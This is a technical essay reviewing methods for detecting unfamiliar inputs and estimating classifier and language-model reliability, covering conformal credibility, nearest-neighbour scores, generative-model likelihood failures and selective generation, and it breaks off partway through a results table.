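The comparison with a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, a general framework for attaching error rates to a model's outputs. Its original version retrains the model for every new input, which is impractical for neural networks, so Papernot and McDaniel used a later variant with a fixed calibration set. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new input doesn't depend on their order. Independent random draws from a single source satisfy this condition.

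The standard p-value, which Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use, also counts the new input itself:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}| + 1}{|A| + 1}$$

Papernot and McDaniel leave out both additions of 1 from the standard formula. Including them in the panda example would raise the credibility from 0.600 to 0.604 and lower the confidence from 0.990 to 0.980. The difference is negligible with many hundreds of calibration images, but the exact guarantee holds only for the standard formula.

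The guarantee is that the true label has a p-value of $\delta$ or less in at most a fraction $\delta$ of cases. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so it is never lower than the true label's. An operator who flags every prediction with a credibility of 5% or less will therefore flag at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. Like a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this rule limits false alarms but not misses.

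The 5% limit also applies to the average across all inputs. If a group supplies 2% of the inputs, the operator could flag all of that group's inputs and stay within the limit.

### Tests on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on three datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used small networks of four or five layers, 75 neighbours per layer, and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Replacing the network's own prediction with the neighbour-based one barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for handwritten digits and found a slightly larger drop, from 99.24% to 98.83%.

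They then tested the digit and house-number networks on two kinds of unfamiliar image. Some came from classes the network had never seen, and others were the usual test images rotated by 45 degrees. The table gives the averages.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters A to J | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
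| House numbers | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction summarises these results as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the network. That is accurate for handwritten digits, but average credibility on the house-number network was 15% and 18%. The paper gives no corresponding averages for traffic signs.

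These averages make credibility look better than it should, because credibility and softmax confidence have different scales. Softmax confidence was above 80% for almost all familiar images, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner measured an average credibility of only 66% on ordinary handwritten digits, so both numbers fell a long way on the letters. Papernot and McDaniel would have needed a measure that does not depend on scale, such as AUROC, to show that credibility separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. A threshold high enough to catch a rotated house number of average credibility, 18%, could also falsely flag up to about 18% of ordinary house numbers.

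On familiar images, softmax confidence was closer than credibility to the share of correct predictions. This is expected because credibility is a p-value, not a probability of being correct. When a network is right 99% of the time, most of its predictions with a credibility of 30% must also be right. Papernot and McDaniel argue that credibility is still more useful because it varies across the whole range, particularly on the house numbers, many of which are hard to read.

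High credibility also helped find mislabelled and ambiguous test images. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. Several of these images were mislabelled, including a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Others were ambiguous, such as house-number crops that showed more than one digit. Papernot and McDaniel found no mislabelled traffic signs.

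This search works for isolated mistakes, because the neighbours have correct labels. It would miss a systematic bias, such as neutral expressions labelled "angry" throughout one group, because the neighbours would have the same wrong label.

Papernot and McDaniel also presented the method as a defence against images deliberately altered to fool a classifier, but later work by Sitawarin and Wagner weakened that claim.

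### A photograph of Barack Obama

The bias study began with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. Stock and Cissé had shown that a ResNet classifier labelled it "basketball" and had presented this as an example of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel downloaded a trained ResNet and the ImageNet training images and reproduced the result. They then found the ten training images labelled "basketball" whose representations at the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's.

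Seven of the ten showed Black players and three showed white players. The basketballs in them were similar in colour to the football in the photograph and, like it, were in the air, often near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the ball might have been important to the prediction.

To check this, they cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest neighbours in that class were all white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, with one hand in the air and a green lawn behind them. Obama's clothing, pose and background in the cropped photograph were similar.

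The crop is the strongest evidence in the study because it tested the effect of changing the input. It shows that the prediction depended on the part of the picture that contained the ball. It doesn't rule out an influence from skin colour, since Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions. Testing that would require photographs that differ only in skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel described the ball as an alternative explanation that might complement the original finding of bias.

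The neighbours are weaker evidence. Seven Black players out of ten means little without knowing how many of ImageNet's basketball pictures show Black players. If half of them did, a random ten would include seven or more about 17% of the time. Papernot and McDaniel also took neighbours only from the class the network had predicted. Every neighbour of the first photograph therefore had to be a basketball picture, and the list could not show whether pictures from other classes were closer. They used one layer and reported no credibility, so they tested only the explanatory part of the method, on two versions of one photograph.

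The neighbours suggest a misleading correlation in the training data between "basketball" and features such as a brown ball in the air and possibly dark skin. ImageNet has plenty of basketball pictures, and the study gives no sign that the photograph was far from them. A coverage score therefore might not have flagged this error, and someone had to look at the neighbours and notice what they had in common.

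The remedies are different too. A developer can fill a sparse region by collecting more examples of the missing people or situations. They can break a correlation by adding examples that contradict it, such as images of Black people holding other kinds of ball, or by removing ambiguous training images. Papernot and McDaniel proposed both of these steps but did not try them.

### Later versions

The full method is hard to run on larger networks because it stores and searches the whole training set once per layer. Huang, Lala and Jha (2024) tested it on six tasks in *CONFINE*, and it ran out of memory on five. On the sixth, diagnosing Covid-19 from wearable sensors, it reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 96.4%, a much larger loss than in the original tests.

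CONFINE, their own method, uses a single layer and replaces the count of labels with a ratio of distances:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \frac{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with label } j}{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}$$

The method kept or improved the accuracy of the original network on all six tasks. The largest gain was from 90.7% to 94.2%, on microscope images of colon tissue, but Huang and colleagues chose the layer and $k$ that gave the highest accuracy on the test images, which makes the gains look larger. The ratio also discards the overall size of the distances, so average distances of 0.03 and 0.2 give the same score as 0.15 and 1.0, even though the second input is five times as far from the training examples.

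Low credibility doesn't necessarily mean that the training set lacks diversity, although Huang and colleagues interpret it that way. In one of their examples, a tissue image received a wrong label with a credibility of 0.045. Its nearest neighbours with the right label and those with other labels all looked very similar to it, at distances of about 0.12 to 0.17. The training set evidently contained similar images with conflicting labels, which suggests an ambiguous image at least as much as a gap in the dataset. More training images might help the network tell the tissues apart, but the low credibility alone can't establish that they would.

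Before searching for neighbours, CONFINE also discards training images that the network misclassifies, which removes noise. But if the network makes more mistakes on one group, the filter removes more of that group's examples, and its members could then look less well covered by the training data than they are.

The tissue images were not exchangeable, because the training and test images came from different patients. With representations from one of the last layers, the true label fell below the p-value threshold much more often than the guarantee allows. The problem disappeared when Huang and colleagues mixed all the images and split them again at random. A calibration set for a face model could mislead in the same way if it contained other photographs of the people in the training set, because the system will mostly be used on strangers.

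Even when the guarantee holds on average, it can fail for particular classes. Conformal methods usually return a prediction set containing every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate. Coverage here means the share of these sets that include the true label. On CIFAR-10, only four of the ten classes reached the target coverage with CONFINE. All ten did when Huang and colleagues compared each candidate label only with calibration images of that class. This leaves fewer images for each comparison. Papernot and McDaniel's 850 traffic signs covered 43 classes, or about 20 images per class, so p-values calculated separately for each class would have moved in steps of about five percentage points. A developer could also calibrate separately for demographic groups, but would need to know who belongs to which group and have enough images of each group.

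A simplified version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors still performs fairly well. Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026) applied it to a single set of representations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, after adapting them to each of 11 datasets. Their own method, *DANCE*, keeps a label only if it appears early enough in the list of an image's nearest neighbours and a neighbour with that label is similar enough to the image, compared with the other neighbours. At an error rate of 5%, DANCE kept an average of 5.0 labels per image, while the older method kept 7.5. But the older method had the most even coverage across classes of all the methods tested. On average, a class's coverage differed from the target by 5.27 percentage points, compared with 5.36 for DANCE. At an error rate of 10%, DANCE was better on both measures.

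*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that predicts an image's class from its neighbours at each layer and records the layer from which these predictions consistently match the network's final output. A late match indicates that the image is difficult for the network to classify. The tool also counts neighbours with disagreeing labels at each layer, much as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does.

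Vellore and Jha extended CONFINE to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language model that can classify text. In one example, a small BERT model had to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage. The credibility was 0.379, and the nearest examples with either answer were about equally far away, at 0.16 to 0.17, so the method returned both answers. A user could see from this that the model had no good basis for choosing. Vellore and Jha call such a display of neighbours a check on plausibility, "not a causal explanation", and the same caution applies to the basketball players.

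Across that dataset, however, credibility was a weak signal of a severe failure. The model wrongly answered "true" to 906 (73%) of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". Credibility averaged 0.58 on those 1,237 questions and 0.65 on the questions whose correct answer was "true". Vellore and Jha attribute the errors to representations that were too similar for the two kinds of question. A false statement could then have mostly true statements as its neighbours, which would support the wrong answer. Calibrating the two answers separately improved coverage for the "false" questions but didn't fully correct it.

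## Why an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer are different things

An operator who uses a coverage score to decide which outputs to trust assumes that atypical inputs get unreliable answers and typical inputs get reliable ones, but both assumptions have clear exceptions.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but it had no "dog" class, so every answer it gave for a dog was wrong. Yet the dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

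Slavutsky and Blei give an example in which a model is right about an input far from its training data but may be wrong about a nearer one. A simple classifier has to learn that the right answer is "no" for numbers below 0 and "yes" for numbers above it. If the training examples all lie between −1 and 1, the model learns roughly where the cut-off is, and it will be right about an input of 5, which is 4 away from the nearest example. If the training examples all lie below −4 or above 4, the model could put the cut-off almost anywhere between −4 and 4. It may then be wrong about an input of 1, although that is only 3 away from the nearest example.

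| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | A new cat, given to the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks | A dog, which the same network represents like a cat |
| **Atypical** | An input of 5, after training between −1 and 1 | An input of 1, after training only below −4 and above 4 |

A threshold on a coverage score would let the dog through and flag the input of 5.

### What a coverage score needs in order to predict errors

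Let $U$ be the inputs that a score flags as unfamiliar and $F$ the ones it accepts. The overall error rate is

$$P(\text{error}) = P(U)\,P(\text{error} \mid U) + P(F)\,P(\text{error} \mid F)$$

The flags are informative about errors only if $P(\text{error} \mid U)$ is well above $P(\text{error} \mid F)$. That requires several things of the model and the data:

- The representation has to record whatever makes an input unfamiliar. This fails for the dog.
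- The score has to give enough weight to the features that record it.
- The model has to do worse where training examples are sparse. This fails for the input of 5.
- Errors have to be rare where examples are plentiful. Ambiguous images, wrong labels and misleading correlations can all cause errors there.

Slavutsky and Blei try to learn from data which kinds of unfamiliarity matter. They use a Bayesian neural network in which the new input affects which weights count as plausible. If a feature hardly varied during training, the data provide little evidence about how much it should affect the prediction. This matters only when an input has an unusual value of that feature, and the uncertainty should then go up. The method has no shifted data to train on, so it simulates shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set, which differ from one another by chance. Slavutsky and Blei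 report better accuracy and better-calibrated uncertainty than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

### Feature collapse

The dogs looked typical because the training task didn't require the network to tell a dog from a cat. A feature such as fur or four legs is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. Researchers use the term "feature collapse" for this overlap between the representations of different inputs. The small BERT model that Vellore and Jha tested had a related problem. It represented true and false statements too similarly, even though the difference mattered to its task.

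One remedy is to include unfamiliar images in training and push the network to be uncertain about them. According to *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, this alleviates feature collapse, and the images can come from real datasets or a generative model. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it got better at detecting most sets of unfamiliar classes, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by over 10%.

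### Training a network to preserve distances

Distance-aware training instead tries to make the network keep different inputs apart. If $h(x)$ is the representation of an input $x$, the aim is to find two positive constants such that, for any two inputs,

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents feature collapse. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the representation a long way.

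Mukhoti and colleagues use spectral normalisation and shortcut connections in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty to help limit how much a layer can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs. A layer with a shortcut connection outputs $x + g(x)$, its input plus a learned change. If spectral normalisation ensures that $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, where $c$ is below 1, then the distance between two outputs is between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times the distance between their inputs.

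The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, it ensures only that ten such layers change distances by a factor between 0.001 and 58. It also doesn't cover layers that shrink the representation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a typical representation has 512 numbers, so some different images must have the same representation. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of similarity, since moving a cat a little to the left changes most of the pixels.

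SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) also uses spectral normalisation, but replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Another method, DUE, combines a Gaussian process with a network trained to preserve distances. Slavutsky and Blei object that such fixed distance measures treat all unfamiliar inputs alike, whether or not the unfamiliarity affects accuracy.

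Squeezing each class into a tighter cluster may make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each representation towards the centre of its class. Ray expected the penalty to improve detection, but the average AUROC on three sets of unfamiliar images was lower with it (93.7% against 94.8%). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher (93.4% against 93.1%). Ray's explanation is that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance and make it harder to detect inputs that fall between classes.

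This is weak evidence, because it compares one training run of each kind. Over five runs with the penalty, the average AUROC was 93.4%, with a spread of 0.9 points, so a difference of 1.2 points between single runs could be partly luck. The result still suggests that separating the training classes more neatly doesn't automatically improve detection.

### Generative models and the likelihood failure

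A generative model learns a probability density over whole images instead of the boundaries between classes. It might seem to avoid feature collapse, since it can't discard a feature merely because no label depends on it. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed that a system could refuse to classify any input with a low density under such a model.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using density to identify unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained Glow, a network that computes an image's density through a chain of invertible steps, on CIFAR-10. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density was about $10^{994}$ times higher for the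 house numbers.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Single-colour images had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but vary less around them. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, data with mean 0 and variance $v$ in every coordinate have an average log density of a constant minus $500v$. Data with a variance of 0.8 therefore have an average log density 100 higher than the Gaussian's own samples. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula that gives house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images almost regardless of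 the network's weights. The formula also correctly predicted that greyer images would get higher densities.

### Typical sets and two objections

House numbers could thus resemble the origin of that Gaussian, with a high density but almost no chance of appearing in a random draw. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea. For a batch of $M$ images, it computes

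$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\,\right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The test flags the batch if the result is above a threshold set on held-out data, so it catches densities that are too high as well as too low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same observation about typical sets and propose a different test.

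The typicality test fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar densities. A Glow model trained on celebrity portraits gave CIFAR-10 pictures nearly the same densities as portraits. With a different generative model, trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters. The test also needs batches, which is a drawback for an operator who has to decide about one photograph. This matters less to a researcher checking whether a dataset covers some group, who can score many images of that group together.

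Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to the typical-set explanation and prove two general results about detection. The first is that any score computed from one input at a time, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution, separates some other distributions from the training distribution no better than chance. The proof assumes only that different inputs can share a score, which is practically unavoidable when one number summarises a whole image.

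In their example, the training distribution is a round two-dimensional Gaussian. They move every draw onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The densities under the original Gaussian are distributed exactly as before, so neither a density score nor a typicality score detects the change.

Real scores show the same kind of trade-off. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), using the density of a model trained on clothing images as the score gave an AUROC of 16.5% on handwritten digits and 100% on noise. Correcting the density for each image's complexity gave 93.2% on digits but only 49.0% on noise. The paper's own method reached 90.9% on digits and 100% on noise. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some distribution will defeat each score, and that distribution may never come up in practice.

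The second result assumes that the two distributions overlap, so some unfamiliar inputs could also have come from the training distribution and no test can be free of errors. A wrong model of the training data can even detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating one Glow model as the true source of the training images and training another to imitate it. The true model detected celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 96%, and the imitation with 98%.

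They also argue that preferring the typical set is arbitrary. For long sequences in which each entry is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% ones but excludes the sequence of all ones, which is the most probable. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, and the detection task gives no reason to prefer the original set.

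Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the distributions don't overlap and the models are inaccurate. Nobody would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 pictures, however many they sampled, so its true density should be 0. A very small error can cause the failure. For example, there might be a million equally likely training images and 10,000 impossible ones. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the impossible images, each of them becomes more likely under the model than any training image, while the average log probability of the training images falls by only 0.01.

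Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the data are expressed. Suppose a measurement falls between 0 and 1 with probability 90% and between 1 and 2 with probability 10%, spread evenly within each interval. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to 90 times its length lowers its density to 0.01, a tenth of the density in the less likely interval, without changing the objects or their probabilities.

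They prove two general versions for densities that are above 0 everywhere in a convex space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). First, some invertible change of representation can give each point almost any density. Second, in two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. Density scores and single-input typicality tests both fail because they depend only on density. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, since stretching changes both by the same factor, but choosing the second density requires guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

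The disagreement is mainly about whether unfamiliar inputs have a density of 0. If they do, no invertible change of representation can raise it, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a perfect model would detect them all. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every image possible. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of zero density is untestable. It seems reasonable for house numbers among animals and vehicles, but much less so for people from an under-represented group, whose faces are rare in the training data but still possible. In that case the distributions overlap, and even perfect knowledge of the density would not guarantee detection.

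Researchers have since found a narrower use for generative models: detecting sensor faults and changes in lighting. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, note that models like Glow tend to capture relations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of a picture. This suits the narrower task but is a weakness for recognising new objects. The paper's method models the fine detail of an image given its coarse structure, and combines density with typicality in one score.

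### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that detection with an ordinary classifier is misconceived from the start. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The question is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, so its representations may leave out what sets an unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar representations. Even with a very large model pretrained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes that are not in ImageNet.
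3. Where the representation does contain the difference, the detector doesn't know which directions to look in. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose the best directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But with one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worked badly for other unfamiliar images.
4. Uncertainty about the class is not a substitute. Familiar photographs that show several objects get low confidence, and confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Many unfamiliar images get high confidence. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.
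5. The usual remedies don't change the question. Uncertainty about a network's weights, for example, shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. An extra class for "anything else" works only if the examples used to train it resemble what comes later. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

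These scores come with no guarantee and often do badly, but the evidence does not show that they are useless. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, but the true limit may be higher, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would find. The fifth premise also applies more to Bayesian methods than to distance-based scores. For example, adding cat pictures to the training data does not bring a teapot closer to its nearest training example unless the new pictures resemble the teapot.

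The best defence of feature-based scores is that an operator usually wants to know whether the answer is wrong, not where the input came from. Suppose a new camera takes a photograph of a cat. If the camera leaves the network's representation unchanged, the network gives the same correct answer as before, and the score doesn't need to flag the photograph. If the camera changes the representation, a distance measured in that representation can detect the change. The features that a network discards can't affect its answer, so a score based on the remaining features measures the unfamiliarity that might affect the answer.

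In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96% accuracy. It was almost as confident on two other datasets as on its own dataset, so its confidence hardly helped to detect the unfamiliar inputs. One of the two, SNLI, has the same task but uses sentences from another source. High confidence on SNLI is a failure of detection but not necessarily a mistake, because the model may well be right. The other, QNLI, has a different task, which is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

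This defence works when the right answer is among the classes, as with a smile classifier and a face from an unfamiliar group. It does not help with the dog, because the right answer is not among the classes. It also fails if the network represents smiling and unsmiling faces from that group in the same way, because the network has then discarded features it needed to tell them apart. Faces that a recognition system often confuses can also look typical, for reasons specific to face matching.

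The defence has some practical support from medicine. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* states that feature-based detection can find failures of medical-imaging models accurately and efficiently but does not show what caused them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors

Most comparisons of coverage scores with softmax confidence and ensembles, including Ray's recent one, measure how well each method detects unfamiliar inputs. The table gives AUROC in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 images come from 50 classes chosen to have nothing in common with CIFAR-10's.

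| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 67.9 |
| Ray's combined score | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

Neighbour distance beat the ensemble on average only because of the noise images. On real photographs the ensemble was better.

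We can learn little from these figures about errors on familiar images. The single network misclassified 1,294 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the ensemble misclassified 466. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag none of these errors. The ensemble's main benefit may therefore be making fewer mistakes, though such a large gap suggests that the single network was poorly trained.

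A simple example shows why softmax confidence can be better than distance at finding such errors. Suppose two classes have centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The point (0, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from both centres, so it is equally likely to belong to either class. The point (−3, 4) has a squared distance of 16 from the first centre and 52 from the second, so under the Gaussian assumption it almost certainly belongs to the first class. The point (−3, 4) is more suspicious by Mahalanobis distance, while (0, 0) is more suspicious by softmax confidence. If both points come from the two known classes, (0, 0) is more likely to be misclassified, as its softmax confidence indicates. But if (−3, 4) comes from a third class, the model's answer is wrong, and the error shows up in the distance but not in the softmax confidence.

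The more useful score therefore depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of images from familiar classes and all images from unknown classes. If 500 of 10,000 images come from unknown classes, the classifier makes 975 errors, and a coverage score that flags exactly those 500 images catches 51% of the errors. If only 50 images come from unknown classes, flagging all of them catches 9% of the errors.

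Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked detection scores by the risk of an undetected error, which is closer to what an operator needs. On convolutional networks, detection scores computed from the raw class outputs did best for unfamiliar images close to the training data. This is a reason not to replace softmax confidence with a coverage score for faces.

Combining the two helps when they miss different errors. Ray's score comes from a small network that takes normalised Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the nearest class centre and the spread of the softmax probabilities as inputs. The network's training data included noise and other house numbers, an advantage that the other scores in the table lacked. However, leaving out the house numbers did no harm in a separate test. Normalisation and the use of an earlier layer as well as the last one may have mattered more.

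Li and colleagues tried a simpler combination, adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence after putting both on the same scale. This improved detection of texture photographs for some models but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Feature collapse limits any such combination because the distance and the class scores both depend on the same representation, so a dog that the network represents as it would a cat gets the same distance and confidence as that cat.

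Separate thresholds for coverage and softmax confidence are easier to interpret than a sum of the two scores. An operator can flag an image if either score is low and record which one caused the flag. Low confidence with good coverage suggests an ambiguous image, whereas low coverage suggests a gap in the training data. The two thresholds together produce more false alarms than either alone, so the operator has to set each one to flag fewer images to keep the same total.

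## Language models and training data too large to compare against

A language model computes a representation at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A developer could in principle compare these representations with those of the training data, as with images, but the training data are usually too large and often secret. OLMo 2, a family of open models, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Storing one layer's representations of all that text would take about 33 petabytes, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Many other developers, including OpenAI, don't disclose their training data.

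It is also less clear what "typical of the training data" means for text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for every five-token sequence in the questions of NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and found that 44% of the sequences never occurred. One of the missing sequences was the ordinary phrase "asked king to send him". A question can therefore have new wording even when its subject is familiar. Familiar wording also does not guarantee that the training data contain the fact the question asks for.

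### Reference sets in place of the training data

The usual substitute is a reference set, a collection of prompts or answers small enough to process. The score then measures distance from the reference set, not from the training data. If the reference set consists of medical questions, a question about baking bread will look unfamiliar, even though the model probably learned from many thousands of recipes. A question about a rare disease may look familiar because it resembles the reference questions, even if the training data barely mention the disease.

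The meaning of the score depends on how the developer chose the reference set. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used examples from the dataset they had trained their model on for its final task, so their score was still based on part of the training data. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, used answers the model had got right. They point out that a model may perform badly on some of its own training data, so resembling those data would not be a sign of reliability. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds similar questions in a set of graded ones and uses the model's record on them as evidence.

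Scores based on graded answers may be better at predicting errors, but they can't reveal dataset bias, because a group of people could be nearly absent from the training data and well represented in the reference set, or the other way round.

### From token representations to one score

A 100-token answer has 100 representations at every layer, and the developer has to reduce them to one score. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library for such scores, suggests averaging the last layer's representations over all generated tokens and computing the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the centre of the reference set. The reference set isn't divided into classes, so one mean and one covariance matrix describe all of it.

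Ren and colleagues also subtract a second distance, measured from a broad background collection of web text:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance is negative when a text fits the reference set better than it fits general web text. Features that make the text unusual by both standards largely cancel out.

Vazhentsev and colleagues reverse the order by computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances. Suppose a one-dimensional reference set has mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer has two tokens, at −3 and 3. If the tokens are averaged first, the result is 0 and the answer looks perfectly typical. But each token has a squared distance of 9, so averaging the squared distances gives 9.

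A middle layer usually worked best. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by computing the average distance at every layer and training a linear regression to predict answer quality from these distances. Their strongest versions also use the probability the model assigned to the whole answer. The method needs graded answers both to build the reference set and to train the regression.

### Selective generation

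Ren and colleagues introduced the term "selective generation" for showing a model's output only when its predicted quality is high enough. They trained a summarisation model on BBC articles and tested it on text from other sources. It summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

Relative distance, computed on the summaries, distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 95.8%. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to its own words, had an AUROC of 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

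Predicting quality was harder. Paid raters scored summaries of text from four sources, including Reddit stories and chat conversations. The table shows how closely each signal's ranking of the summaries matched the raters' ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Signal | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
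| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Separate model that checks factual consistency | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and relative distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to summary quality. It became useful for predicting quality when the sources were mixed, probably because distance differed by source and the model summarised some sources much better than others. An operator whose users all send familiar kinds of text would gain little from measuring it.

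In a translation experiment, by contrast, a failure of detection did no harm. None of the scores could distinguish legal texts from the familiar test data, with AUROCs of 51% at most, but the model translated the legal texts well, so it was right to keep those translations.

### Density scores since 2025

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their method on eleven datasets with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most suspicious ones are discarded. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for random rejection and negative for rankings worse than random. Distances based on averaged representations mostly scored around 0 or below. The table gives results for Llama on four of the datasets.

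| Score | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8k (school mathematics) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
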